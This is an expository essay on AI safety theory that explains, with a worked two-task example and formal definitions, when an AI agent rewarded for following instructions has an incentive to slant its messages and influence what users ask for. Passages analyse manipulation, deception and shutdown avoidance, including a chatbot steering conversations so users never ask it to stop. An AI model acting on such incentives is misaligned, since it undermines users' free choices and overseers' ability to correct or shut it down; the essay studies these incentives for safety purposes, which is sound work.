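# Why an agent whose utility depends on human instructions has a reason to influence them

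## What does it mean for an agent's utility to depend on instructions?

People who build AI systems usually want them to do what users ask, and an obvious way to achieve this is to reward a system for carrying out instructions. The system can then increase its reward either by getting better at the work or by bringing about instructions that yield more reward. AI safety researchers have worried about the second possibility for over a decade, and since 2019 they have had a graphical method for working out when a system can do this.

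Suppose an assistant sends its user a message, the user then orders task A or task B, and the assistant earns a fixed reward only if it completes the ordered task. The reward is the same for both tasks, but the assistant is more reliable at A, so it earns more on average when the user orders A. It can send a neutral message or a slanted one that makes A look attractive, and users who read the slanted message order A more often. The assistant therefore earns more on average by sending the slanted message. This incentive comes from the difference in difficulty between the tasks, even though nobody wrote a preference for A into the reward. The assistant also never disobeys, so checking whether it follows orders would reveal nothing wrong.

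In this literature, an *agent* is any system that optimises an objective. Its "incentives" are used to predict its behaviour and imply nothing about whether it wants anything. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) assume only that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it attain its goals. They use this assumption to predict its behaviour without examining how it works inside, and they admit that the predictions are imperfect.

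The objective is a number called the *utility* (U), which in the example is the payment. The assistant cannot know the payment when it writes the message, because the user may order either task and the assistant may fail at either. It therefore maximises *expected utility*, the sum of each possible payment multiplied by its probability. Its *decision* (D) is the choice of message, and the *instruction* (I) is the order for A or B. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a decision to everything the agent might observe beforehand. If the assistant sees nothing before it writes, a policy just picks one of the two messages or chooses between them at random. If it can first see whether the user is in a hurry, a policy can slant the message for hurried users and keep it neutral for the rest. A policy is *optimal* when no other policy has higher expected utility.

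The assistant acts a second time, when it does the task. In the simplest models, that later behaviour is fixed in advance, so the assistant attempts whatever the user ordered and succeeds with a given probability. A model of the later choice would describe how the assistant responds to an order rather than how it affects one.

### Drawing the situation

A *causal influence diagram* shows which things can affect which. It is a directed acyclic graph, meaning a set of nodes joined by arrows, where following the arrows never leads back to the same node. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, sort the nodes into decisions, utilities and everything else. An arrow from one node to another means the first has a direct causal influence on the second. Arrows into a decision, in particular, show what the agent can observe before it chooses.

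For the assistant the basic diagram has three nodes in a row:

message (D) → instruction (I) → payment (U)

The first arrow is there because the wording affects the order. The second is there because the order affects the payment by determining which task counts and therefore how likely the assistant is to succeed. This second arrow is what it means for an agent's utility to depend on instructions. An assistant on a flat fee has no such arrow in its diagram, so it has no reason to slant its messages, but it also has no reason to do as the user asks. This tradeoff is much of what makes the subject difficult.

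A *directed path* is a chain of arrows that all point the same way, and here one runs from D through I to U. No arrow goes straight from the message to the payment, so the message can change the payment only by changing the instruction. Suppose the diagram also had a node for the user's earlier opinion of the two tasks, with an arrow into the instruction. A directed path would run from that opinion to the payment, so the opinion would affect what the assistant earns. But no directed path would run from the message to the opinion, because the user formed it before the message arrived and the assistant could not change it. A directed path from the decision through the instruction to the utility indicates a *control incentive* on the instruction, which means, roughly, that the agent's expected utility depends on how its decision changes the instruction.

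The closest worked example in the literature is a content recommender, which Everitt and colleagues use throughout their 2021 paper. An algorithm chooses posts to show, the posts affect the user's opinions, and both the posts and the opinions affect how often the user clicks. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, not polarising posts that make the user's clicks more predictable. The user's opinions play the same role as the instruction in the two-task example, because the system's actions affect them and they affect its utility.

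This only works if the arrows are causal. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) explains why with the example of a garden sprinkler that is on half the time. When it is on, the grass is healthy nine times in ten, and when it is off, one time in ten. Someone who sees healthy grass should be 90% confident that the sprinkler is on. Someone who lays healthy turf there learns nothing about the sprinkler and should stay at 50%. Laying the turf is an *intervention*, which replaces whatever normally determines a variable with a constant. The arrows into the variable no longer affect it, but everything downstream still responds to it as usual.

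In the two-task example, the intervention "set the instruction to B", written do(I = B), means that an order for B arrives whatever message the assistant sent, as if a third party had typed the order. The payment then still depends on the assistant's skill at B, but not on the message. Seeing an order for B without intervening differs from this intervention because the order is some evidence that the assistant sent the neutral message.

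A diagram leaves out how strong any of these effects are, and many quite different situations share the same one. Filling in the details gives a *structural causal influence model*. It consists of

- the diagram itself;
- for every node other than the decision, a random term that stands for whatever the model omits, with a probability distribution over those terms;
- for every such node, a function that computes its value from the nodes with arrows into it and from its random term.

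For the instruction, the random term can be the user's type. Some users always order A, some always order B, and some order A only after reading the slanted message. The function takes the type and the message and returns the order. The decision has no function until the agent adopts a policy, which then serves as that function. The completed model determines the probability of every outcome, and therefore the expected payment.

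User types are needed to answer questions about a single case, such as whether this user, who read the slanted message and ordered A, would have ordered A after the neutral one. The probability of an order for A after each message is not enough to settle this. Carey gives two versions of the garden that agree on the result of every intervention but imply different answers to a question of this form. The formal definition of a control incentive relies on such counterfactuals, so the later papers use structural models rather than probabilities alone.

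### Corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent with a mistaken goal that its programmers want to correct. The correction is a loss by the standard of the mistaken goal, so by default a capable agent has an incentive to resist it, including by deceiving the programmers. The paper calls an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists outside correction, and sets four minimum conditions. The agent must tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least report the fault. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

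The two-task assistant makes the second condition hard to meet. Soares and colleagues studied this condition in a small model in which the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The button serves as an instruction with only two possible values. They asked for a utility function that gives the agent no incentive to prevent the press and none to cause it. The incentive to cause it matters because an agent that gets very high utility from obeying a shutdown request gains by being switched off, and might do something harmful on purpose so that the programmers press the button. In their analysis, roughly speaking, the agent tries to influence whether the button is pressed whenever it expects more utility in one of the two cases than in the other. The assistant with its easy and hard task is in the same position. Nayebi (2026) still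 defines corrigibility by restating the list of requirements from that model.

Soares and colleagues thought that adding a penalty for manipulation was generally an unsatisfactory fix, because the penalised agent still gains by changing what the programmers believe. It therefore has a reason to search for ways of doing so that the penalty's definition of manipulation doesn't cover. They wanted designs in which the incentive to manipulate never arises. This demanding standard explains why so much of the later work is about what an agent stands to gain as well as what it does.

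### Influence and manipulation

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them". Their running example is a highly capable future chatbot whose training rewards it for the time people spend talking to it. The chatbot can influence the user's instructions by shaping the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop. It can also fail in a separate way, by disobeying a request to stop and opening a new chat window to carry on.

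The difficult word in the description is "inappropriately". *Influence* is any causal effect on the instruction. *Manipulation* is influence that the human would object to, and deception is a clear example. Suppose the assistant sends a third kind of message, which truthfully warns the user that it often fails at B. Some users will switch to A, and most will be glad of the warning. This honest assistant has the same diagram as the slanting one, including the arrow from message to instruction, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible, not whether the user would object to it.

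Soares and colleagues found the same gap. They consider an action that sacrifices some of the agent's ordinary goal to make a button press less likely, but warn that this description is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. For example, an agent might spend extra effort making sure that a new system it builds is corrigible. There is nothing wrong with that effort, even though it takes away from the agent's ordinary goal, reassures the programmers, and makes them less likely to press the button.

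An agent can also influence people by withholding information. Carey and Everitt list this, along with threats and deception, among the main ways a powerful agent might avoid shutdown. They also acknowledge that their formal standard for safe shutdown allows an agent to manipulate people about other matters, provided it does enough good to outweigh the harm. For example, an agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

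Purpose matters too. Carey points out that a recommender may change its users' opinions without gaining from it, for instance if the persuasive videos happen to be ones users would have clicked on anyway. The changed opinions are then a *side effect*. They may still do harm, but changing them was not part of the reason those videos were the best choice.

An agent can therefore have a reason to influence its instructions without having a reason to manipulate anyone. It has a reason to manipulate only if some objectionable means would yield more utility than every acceptable one. The two-task example stipulates this condition, because the assistant's only alternative to a slanted message is a neutral one that brings in fewer orders for A. If the assistant could also give the honest warning, the condition could easily fail.

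### From decision analysis to AI incentives

Decision analysts have used influence diagrams since the 1970s to help people make better choices. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) applies them to machine learning systems. It shows how to tell from the diagram's graph alone which variables an agent could benefit from observing and which it could benefit from setting.

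Their answer to the second question was too broad. Carey and colleagues objected in 2020 that, by the 2019 definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even when the program has no way to cause this. They limited the definition to variables the agent's decision can affect, and called the result a control incentive. The 2021 AAAI paper by Everitt and colleagues combined the two lines of work and renamed the concept the *instrumental* control incentive.

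Carey's June 2024 thesis contains an extended version of that paper, and he and his co-authors released a separate version in June 2025. According to the 2025 abstract, an instrumental control incentive indicates whether an agent's policy serves to manipulate part of its environment, such as "the preferences or instructions of a user". "Manipulate" is used loosely here, because the definition requires only that the agent's utility depend on its effect on the variable. An assistant that gets more utility by giving honest advice therefore meets the definition, as does one that gets more by giving slanted advice.

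## Why does a causal path through the instruction give a reason to influence it?

Adding numbers to the two-task example shows how much utility the assistant gains from a slanted message and where that gain comes from. The assistant gets a utility of 10 if it completes the task the user orders and 0 if it fails. It succeeds at A 90% of the time and at B 50% of the time. After a neutral message, 40% of users order A, compared with 80% after a slanted one, and the rest order B. The example also assumes that the assistant does the ordered task as well as it can, so its only decision is which message to send. This keeps the example within the single-decision models that the published theorems cover.

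### What the slanted message is worth

It is easiest to work backwards from the order. An order for A is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the assistant on average, and an order for B is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. These are the *attainable values* V(A) and V(B), where V(i) means the highest expected utility that the agent can reach once the human has given instruction i. Each message leads to a mixture of the two:

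- neutral message: 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.6
- slanted message: 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.2

The slanted message brings in 1.6 more, so always sending it is the only optimal policy.

All of that 1.6 comes from users who change their order. Suppose 40% of users always order A, 20% always order B, and the other 40% order A only if they read the slanted message. Users whose order never changes bring in the same average payment whichever message they read. Users in the last group each bring in 9 instead of 5 if they read the slanted message, which raises the average across all users by 40% of 4, or 1.6.

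The general rule for two instructions takes a few lines of algebra. Write p(d) for the probability that the user orders A after message d, and c(d) for anything else that sending d costs the assistant. The expected utility of sending d is

p(d) × V(A) + [1 − p(d)] × V(B) − c(d)

which rearranges to

V(B) + p(d) × [V(A) − V(B)] − c(d).

Subtracting the neutral message's expected utility from the slanted message's cancels the V(B) at the front and leaves

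gain = [p(slanted) − p(neutral)] × [V(A) − V(B)] − [c(slanted) − c(neutral)].

So the gain is the change in the instruction's probability times the difference in attainable value, minus the value the agent loses by exerting the influence. In the example, this is 0.4 × 4 − 0 = 1.6.

Because the rule multiplies the change in probability by the difference in value, the agent gains nothing from influence if either is zero. A more capable assistant can therefore have either a weaker or a stronger reason to slant its messages. If it learned to complete A 99% of the time and B 95% of the time, the difference in value would shrink to 0.4 and the gain to 0.16. If it instead became persuasive enough that every user ordered A after the slanted message, the gain would grow to 2.4.

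The cost covers whatever the agent loses by influencing the user, such as time, effort or an expected penalty. For example, a 10% chance of a fine of 16 is an expected loss of 1.6, which would make the assistant indifferent between the two messages. An honest warning that moved as many users to A at the same cost would be worth just as much to the assistant as the slanted message.

With more than two instructions, the first part of the rule is the sum, over all instructions, of the change in each one's probability times its attainable value. A shutdown request counts as one more instruction. If being shut down is worth 0 to an agent and carrying on is worth 6.6, a message that lowers the chance of shutdown from 10% to 5% is worth 0.05 × 6.6 = 0.33, before subtracting any utility the agent loses by sending it.

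The rule assumes that V(A) and V(B) are the same after either message. If slanted messages gave users unrealistic expectations that made A harder to complete to their satisfaction, V(A) would depend on the message. The message would then affect the payment in two ways, and subtracting a fixed cost would no longer separate the two effects.

### Changing the order and nothing else

To handle cases like that, the definition of a control incentive has to isolate the part of a decision's effect that passes through one variable. Carey and colleagues give the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. This affects test results by changing attendance, but also directly, for instance by letting students revise from the recording. The effect through attendance alone is how test results would change if the lecture stayed offline but attendance changed as if it were online. The students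 who would have skipped the online lecture would still skip it, but would have no recording to watch.

For the assistant, the same construction has three steps.

1. Fix a policy and all the random terms. Here that means a particular user and a particular run of luck at each task. The model then determines the message, the order and the payment U.
2. Replace the message with some message d and work out what this user would have ordered. Call that order I_d.
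3. Restore the original message, set the order to I_d by an intervention, and work out the payment again. Call it U(I_d).

U(I_d) is a *nested counterfactual* because one hypothetical change (a different message) determines another (a different order). The user orders as though the assistant had sent d, while everything else responds to the message the assistant actually sent.

The instruction has a *control incentive* if, under every optimal policy, some decision d makes the expected value of U(I_d) different from the expected value of U:

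E[U(I_d)] ≠ E[U].

If the agent observes something before it decides, both averages cover only the cases that match what it observed. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues explained the idea informally by supposing that the agent could choose how D affects the variable independently of how D affects everything else, and then asking, "would that choice matter?"

In an Alignment Forum post, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe the same test as giving the agent two copies of its decision. The first copy affects the world only through the variable in question, and the second affects it in every other way. The variable has a control incentive if the first copy affects the agent's utility. For the assistant, the first copy is the message the user reads before ordering, and the second determines everything else that follows from the message, including its cost.

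Under the optimal policy, both copies are slanted and the expected payment is 8.2. Switching only the user's copy to neutral lowers the chance of an order for A to 0.4 and the expected payment to 6.6. Because the two payments differ, the order has a control incentive. Switching only the other copy does not change the expected payment, because in the basic diagram the message affects the payment only through the order. For the same reason, U(I_d) here equals the payment after simply sending d.

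The two differ once slanting the message itself lowers the assistant's utility. The table shows four versions of the example in which it does so by a fixed amount. The last column gives the assistant's expected utility when it sends its best message but the user orders as though it had sent the other one.

| Cost of slanting | Neutral message | Slanted message | Best message | Best message, but orders follow the other one |
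|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | 8.2 | slanted | 6.6 |
| 1 | 6.6 | 7.2 | slanted | 5.6 |
| 1.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 | either | 8.2 if it sends neutral, 5.0 if it sends slanted |
| 2 | 6.6 | 6.2 | neutral | 8.2 |

The last column differs from the assistant's best result by 1.6 in every row, so all four versions have a control incentive on the order. In the last row, though, the assistant sends the neutral message. It would gain if more users ordered A, but it would lose more utility by persuading them. A control incentive is therefore a reason to influence the instruction, but other considerations can outweigh it.

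This is also why the definition uses "≠" rather than "<". Carey and colleagues describe an agent that can either benefit from controlling the variable or lose utility by losing control of it. An assistant that already slants its messages would lose utility if users ordered as though they had read neutral ones. If an assistant doesn't slant its messages because doing so would lose it more utility than it gained, it would benefit from users ordering as though they had read slanted ones.

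Suppose instead that the assistant were equally good at both tasks and sent slanted messages only because they were quicker to write. Users would still order A more often, but this would be a side effect. The order would have no control incentive, because U(I_d) would have the same average as U.

Carey compares control incentives with *intent*, using a definition from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018). Roughly, an agent that chose one message over a worse one intended to influence the order if the worse message would have done at least as well had it led to the same orders. When the penalty for slanting is 1, the assistant picks the slanted message and gets 7.2. A neutral message would get 8.2 if it led to the same orders, so the assistant intended to influence the order. When the penalty is 2, it picks the neutral message and gets 6.6. A slanted message would get only 4.6 if it led to the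 same orders, so the assistant had no such intent, even though the control incentive is still there. Intent therefore comes closer to explaining what the agent did. Intent also depends on the agent's beliefs, because Carey applies the definition to a model of them, whereas a control incentive depends on how the world works.

In statistics, the difference of 1.6 is called a *natural indirect effect*. The term is used in the study of mediation, which concerns how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. The first part of the gain rule is this indirect effect, and the cost is the direct effect.

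Measuring an indirect effect can be difficult because it combines two situations that never occur together, such as a user who receives a slanted message but orders as though it had been neutral. Carey warns that experiments sometimes cannot identify such quantities without further assumptions. In the two-task example, it is enough to assume that the random terms are independent. An experimenter could send neutral messages to one group and count the orders for A, then send slanted messages to a separate group, replace those users' orders with random ones, and record the average utility for each task. Combining the results gives the expected value of U(I_d). The method would fail if persuadable users also tended to bring easier versions of B, because the average utility for B would then be wrong for the users whose orders change.

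### Some decision or every decision?

The published definitions differ in a way that affects their meaning. The 2020 definition by Carey and colleagues requires that for every optimal policy there is some observation the agent might make, and some alternative decision d, for which the two expected values differ. The 2021 definition by Everitt and colleagues fixes the observation first, then requires the values to differ for every optimal policy. It doesn't specify whether they must differ for some d or for every d, and neither does the version in Carey's thesis.

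The condition cannot be that the two expected values differ for every d. If an optimal policy involves no randomness and d is the decision it makes anyway, the user orders exactly what they would have ordered, and the two expected values are equal. Every model has at least one optimal policy without randomness, so if the condition had to hold for every d, no variable could ever have a control incentive, and the theorem about when these incentives arise would be false. The proof in the 2021 paper also uses one particular d to give an example of an incentive.

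This still leaves open whether one d has to work for all optimal policies. The question matters when the penalty for slanting is exactly 1.6, because both messages are then optimal. To reveal the incentive, d must be "slanted" if the assistant sends the neutral message and "neutral" if it sends the slanted one, so neither value works for both policies. The order therefore has a control incentive under the 2020 wording, but would not have one if a single d had to work for every optimal policy. The 2020 wording gives the more sensible answer, because the assistant's expected utility depends on how the user responds, whichever message it sends.

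The 2021 definition fixes the observation first, but it agrees with the 2020 definition about which variables have a control incentive, as long as d is allowed to depend on the policy. With a single decision, what the agent does after one observation doesn't affect its expected utility after another. Suppose the 2021 condition fails, so that for each possible observation, the two expected values are equal under some optimal policy. Combining what each of these policies does after its own observation gives a single optimal policy under which the two values are equal after every observation, so the 2020 condition fails too.

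### The criterion and why it works

The diagram alone is enough to rule out a control incentive, without the numbers needed to compute U(I_d). A diagram with one decision admits a control incentive on a variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to a utility node (Everitt et al., 2021, Theorem 18). A diagram *admits* an incentive if at least one model with that diagram has it, so a path does not guarantee that a particular agent has the incentive.

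The "only if" half, called *soundness*, is the one a designer can rely on, because it guarantees that there is no control incentive without a directed path from D through I to U, whatever the numbers in the model are. A diagram without such a path must lack either a directed path from D to I or one from I to U, because joining the two would create a path from D through I to U.

If no directed path runs from the decision D to the instruction I, changing the decision to d does not change the instruction. The instruction gets its value from its own random term and the nodes with arrows into it, which get their values the same way, and so on back through the diagram. D is not one of these nodes, because otherwise a directed path would run from D to I. Every function used to compute the instruction therefore receives the same inputs as before and returns the same value, so I_d = I. Setting the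 instruction to I_d gives it the value it already had, so U(I_d) = U.

**If there is no path from I to U**, the utility does not depend on the instruction, so setting the instruction to any value leaves the utility unchanged. Setting it to I_d therefore again gives U(I_d) = U.

In either case, the two utilities are equal for every combination of random terms, every decision d and every policy, optimal or not. Their averages are therefore equal, so there is no control incentive.

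In one version of the lecture example, Carey and colleagues add student illness, the number of graduate students in the class, and the reviews of the lecturer's recent paper. Putting the lecture online affects attendance, and attendance affects test results, so the diagram admits a control incentive on attendance. Illness and the number of graduate students also affect attendance, but the lecturer's decision can't change them, so neither has a control incentive. The paper's reviews have none either, both because the decision doesn't affect them and because they don't affect test results.

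Carey's thesis extends the theorem from one variable to a group of variables. The path must then pass through at least one member of the group. This helps a designer who wants to draw a user's first order and later clarifications as separate nodes. The printed proof appears to contain a slip. It relies on certain variables being "non-descendants" of the utility, but that is true of every other variable in the diagram, because utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. The argument works if the word is "non-ancestors", meaning variables from which no directed path leads to the utility.

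Because the proof uses no numbers, a designer who knows that one of the two paths is missing can rule out the incentive without knowing how persuasive the agent is or how much utility it gets from each task. But the designer needs the correct diagram, and watching how the agent performs may not be enough to find it. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which a decision D is either 0 or 1 and a variable X always copies it. In one model the utility is X + D, and in another it is 2 × D. Any policy produces the same results in both models, but X affects the utility only in the first, so the agent has a control incentive on X only in that model. Telling the models apart requires changing X without changing D, or knowing how the utility is calculated.

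### What the agent would control if it could

Before control incentives, the main concept for this kind of question was *value of control*, which decision analysts introduced in the 1980s. A variable has value of control if the agent could get more expected utility by choosing how that variable is set, as well as making its usual decision. In the two-task example, an assistant that could set the order directly would always choose A and earn 9 on average. With its best message, it earns 8.2, so the order's value of control is 0.8.

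A variable can have value of control even if the agent can't affect it. In their Alignment Forum post, Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn. He would benefit from controlling the weather because it affects his grass, but turning on his sprinkler has no effect on the weather. The weather therefore has value of control but no control incentive. The same is true of a user's earlier opinion of the two tasks.

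A variable in a diagram passes the test for value of control if a directed path runs from it to the utility after we delete the arrows from observations that cannot help the agent decide. Without the deletion, the test would also pick out variables that the agent can ignore. Mr Jones can see whether his newspaper has arrived before he decides about the sprinkler, so a directed path runs from the newspaper through his decision to the grass. But the newspaper gives him no information about how much water the lawn needs, so he gains nothing by controlling when it arrives.

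The 2021 paper presents control incentives as a refinement of value of control. This is right for diagrams, since every diagram that admits a control incentive on the instruction also admits value of control on it. A path from the decision through the instruction to the utility contains a path from the instruction to the utility. The diagram has no cycles, so this second path cannot run back through the decision, and deleting arrows into the decision leaves it intact.

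In a particular model, however, an instruction can have a control incentive but no value of control. Suppose the slanted message persuades every user to order A. The assistant then earns 9, and setting the order directly would add nothing. Its expected utility still depends on its influence, because it would fall to 6.6 if users ordered as though they had read the neutral message. If the slanted message persuaded nobody, the control incentive would disappear and the order's value of control would be 2.4. Between these extremes, making the message more persuasive raises the gain from influence and lowers the value of control by the same amount.

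So an agent's value of control over its instructions can be low either because it has no stake in what the human asks for or because it already determines what the human asks for. The two-copies test distinguishes these cases because it compares the agent's actual influence with different influence rather than with complete control. Value of control is more useful for anticipating what would happen if the agent gained new abilities. For example, an assistant that cannot reach users before they form an opinion has no control incentive on that opinion. If a designer lets it contact them earlier, the diagram gains an arrow from the message to the opinion and then admits a control incentive.

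## Does the path guarantee an incentive or only allow one?

By the theorem, a diagram with a directed path from the message through the order to the payment *admits* a control incentive, which means the assistant may gain by influencing the order but need not. An assistant equally good at both tasks would have the same diagram and no such incentive. Carey accepts that the criterion gives a definite answer only when the path is missing.

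How much this matters depends on how rare the models without an incentive are. If they arise only by unlikely coincidence, a designer who finds a path should assume the incentive is there unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.

### The completeness proof

The "if" half of the theorem, called *completeness*, is that every one-decision diagram with such a path has at least one model with the incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove this by constructing such a model, which they can do however many other nodes and arrows the diagram contains.

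1. Pick one directed path from D through I to U.
2. Let the decision and every variable on the path take only the values 0 and 1.
3. Make each variable on the path copy the one before it, so that the first copies the decision, the second copies the first, and so on up to the utility.
4. Fix every other variable at 0, including any other utility nodes.

The utility now equals the decision, which is either 0 or 1, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1. To test for a control incentive, we keep the decision at 1 but give the instruction the value it would have had if the decision were 0. The instruction becomes 0, and everything after it on the path copies that 0. The expected utility drops from 1 to 0, so the instruction has a control incentive.

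In the two-task example, this model has every user order A after a slanted message and B after a neutral one. The assistant gets a utility of 1 when the user orders A and 0 when the user orders B. No real users are this easy to steer, but "admits" requires only one model with the incentive, and that model can be extreme.

The proof works because a function need not depend on all of its inputs. Suppose the diagram also had an arrow straight from the message to the payment, to allow for the cost of slanting. In the copying model, the payment still wouldn't depend directly on the message. We can also easily build a model without the incentive by choosing a payment that doesn't depend on the order. Every diagram with a path from D through I to U therefore has some models with a control incentive on the instruction and some without.

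Completeness shows that no test that uses only the diagram can do better. A test that ruled out an incentive in more diagrams would have to do so for at least one with a path from D through I to U, and the copying model for that diagram would be a counterexample. To find out more, a designer needs to know something about the numbers behind the diagram.

### How often the incentive is present

In 2024 Carey called it an open question how often an incentive is present when the diagram admits one, and suggested that an argument about the volume of the exceptions might answer it. The derivation below is an original argument of this kind, not a published result. Like the theorem, it covers the setting with one decision and finitely many values for each variable.

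The two-task example shows the idea. Write s(A) and s(B) for the assistant's chances of success at each task. Before costs, the gain from slanting is

10 × [p(slanted) − p(neutral)] × [s(A) − s(B)].

This is zero only if both messages bring in the same number of orders for A or the assistant is equally good at both tasks. The four probabilities in the formula define a point in a four-dimensional cube. Each equality holds only on a three-dimensional slice of that cube, which has no four-dimensional volume, just as a line has no area. Such a slice has *measure zero*, so a point drawn at random, with probability spread smoothly over the cube, has zero probability of landing on it.

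The same reasoning works for any diagram with the path, provided that each variable on the path can take at least two values.

1. Treat each random term as choosing a rule for its variable, as the user's type did for the order. With finitely many values there are finitely many rules, and the parameters of the model are the probabilities of those rules.
2. Suppose the agent makes decision a, and compare it with some alternative d. Once every rule is fixed, U and U(I_d) are definite numbers. The random terms are independent, so the probability of any combination of rules is a product of parameters. The difference E[U(I_d)] − E[U] is therefore a sum of products of parameters, in other words a polynomial.
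3. This polynomial is not zero everywhere. In a version of the copying model, the first variable on the path records whether the decision was a, the rest pass the answer along, and the utility is higher if it was. Switching the instruction to I_d then lowers the utility.
4. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero. There are finitely many pairs of decisions, and combining finitely many sets of measure zero gives another one.
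5. The difference in expected utility between any two decisions is also a polynomial that is not zero everywhere, so ties for the best decision have measure zero too. Outside all these sets, the agent has a single optimal decision, and U(I_d) differs from U on average for every alternative d.

If the agent observes something first, the argument applies to each possible observation separately. The difference multiplied by the probability of the observation is still a polynomial. So for almost every choice of parameters, a path from the decision through the instruction to the utility comes with a control incentive.

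Research on learning causal graphs from data contains a similar result. A probability distribution is *faithful* to a graph if its variables have no independences beyond those the arrows imply. Unfaithful distributions can arise when two paths cancel out, so that a cause and its effect look unrelated. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) restates two theorems about how rare this is. Spirtes and colleagues proved in 1993 that unfaithful parameter settings have measure zero in linear models with Gaussian noise. Meek proved the same for discrete variables in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* (2013), which dates from 1995.

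Neither theorem settles the question about incentives, because faithfulness concerns whether variables depend on each other at all, while an incentive depends on averages. For example, a message could make the payment more variable without changing its average. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about the value of observing a variable, which is why they had to construct a model for that proof too.

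The exceptions also differ, because two effects that cancel can hide a dependence without removing a control incentive. This happens, for example, when the penalty for slanting is exactly 1.6.

Exact zeros may be rare while very small values are common. In *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, Uhler, Bühlmann and colleagues (2012) represent the unfaithful settings as surfaces inside a cube. The surfaces have no volume, but the regions close to them do. Very weak dependence can't be distinguished from none with limited data, so a learning algorithm requires the true distribution to be some distance from the surfaces. Uhler and colleagues found that distributions too close to them can fill a surprisingly large part of the cube.

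Incentives can also be present but very small. Suppose the four probabilities in the two-task example are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. One message will always be better than the other, but about 15% of the time the difference will be less than 0.1, or 1% of the payment. Extra steps between the message and the payment make small effects more common, because each step multiplies the effect by another factor that is usually well below 1. The derivation therefore supports the claim that an incentive is almost always present, but not that it is large enough to matter.

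Chickering (2012) extended the faithfulness theorems to parameters that a computer stores in a fixed number of bits. Exact coincidences then have a positive probability, but an upper bound on that probability shrinks exponentially as the number of bits grows. For example, two success chances drawn at random with 8 bits each are equal one time in 256.

The derivation is weakest where it assumes random parameters, because people choose many of the numbers in a real system. For example, the assistant gets a reward of exactly 10 for either task, and random draws would never produce two equal rewards. The assistant still has an incentive here because the tasks differ in their chances of success. But a simpler assistant that sets a timer for either five or ten minutes will succeed every time, so if both settings have the same reward, it gains nothing by steering the user towards one of them.

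### When every instruction is worth the same

The most important exception, which the timer illustrates, is when every instruction has the same attainable value v. Ignoring any utility lost by sending it, the gain from a message is the sum of each instruction's change in probability times its attainable value. The probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the message, so the changes add up to 0. The gain is therefore v × 0 = 0, and the agent gets nothing from changing what the user orders, however persuasive the agent is.

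For the agent to have no incentive to influence instructions, only those whose probability it can change need to have equal attainable value. If 10% of users order a third task C whatever they read, C's attainable value makes no difference, because the agent cannot change the probability of C.

When tasks have unequal values, the gains and losses from influencing users can also cancel out by chance. Suppose three tasks are worth 9, 7 and 5, and a message moves 20% of users away from the task worth 7, half of them to each of the others. The assistant gains 0.2 from users who move to the task worth 9 and loses 0.2 from those who move to the task worth 5. But a message that moved only the users who switch to the task worth 9 would still benefit the assistant. Only equal values ensure that the assistant can't gain from any shift between the instructions.

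Exactly equal values are a coincidence of measure zero, but a designer can create them deliberately. In the two-task example, the designer can keep the payment for A at 10 and raise the payment for B to 18. The attainable values are then 0.9 × 10 = 9 and 0.5 × 18 = 9, so the assistant no longer gains from getting one order rather than the other. Utility indifference aims for this equality in general by adding compensation to the utility.

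The designer has to get the numbers right. If the assistant succeeds at B 55% of the time, V(B) is 9.9 and the neutral message earns 0.36 more than the slanted one. This incentive is smaller than the original 1.6, but it now favours orders for B. The remaining incentive always equals the change in probability times the error in value, so the same error matters more when the agent is more persuasive.

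The direction of the incentive can depend on choices a designer may consider unimportant. The informal post *Optimisation in manipulating humans* considers an AI system that earns utility by maximising whichever goal the human agrees to. The system does best if the human agrees to the goal it can most easily score highly on, and multiplying one goal's utility by a constant can change which goal that is.

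The two-task assistant has the same problem. If the designer doubled the payment for B to 20, V(B) would be 10 and the assistant would gain from getting orders for B instead of A. If messages could not affect orders, the change would be harmless, because the assistant would still do each ordered task as well as it could. The post suggests that if rescaling the payments changes what the human ends up wanting, the system is probably manipulating the human.

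The post also describes a case that this check would miss. The system might turn the human into a "yes-man" who agrees to anything it proposes, and this would benefit the system under a wide range of utility functions.

Yes-men also show how an incentive can remain when two instructions have equal value. Suppose the assistant is paid 10 for completing either A or B. On half of all days it succeeds at A 90% of the time and at B 50% of the time, and on the other days these rates are reversed. It learns which kind of day it is only when it starts work, so an order to do either task is worth 7 on average. A designer who compared only A and B would conclude that the assistant has nothing to gain from influencing users. But if a user says "you choose", the assistant can wait, pick the easier task and earn 9 on average, so it gains 2 for every user it persuades to say this. To remove the incentive,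 every instruction the agent could bring about must have equal value, including any the designer did not think of.

### What an incentive does not predict

Even when a control incentive is definitely present, we can infer little from it about what the agent will do. The definition requires two expected utilities to differ but doesn't specify which is higher. If the assistant were better at B than at A, it would gain from more orders for B, and there would still be a control incentive on the order. For a shutdown request, which expected utility is higher determines whether the agent has a reason to prevent the request or provoke it.

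The agent may even have a reason to keep the instruction as it is. Carey discusses *impact measures*, which penalise an agent for moving a variable away from a baseline. If a designer penalised the assistant whenever its messages changed a user's order, the penalty would add another path from the order to the utility. The order could then have a control incentive because the assistant would benefit from leaving it unchanged.

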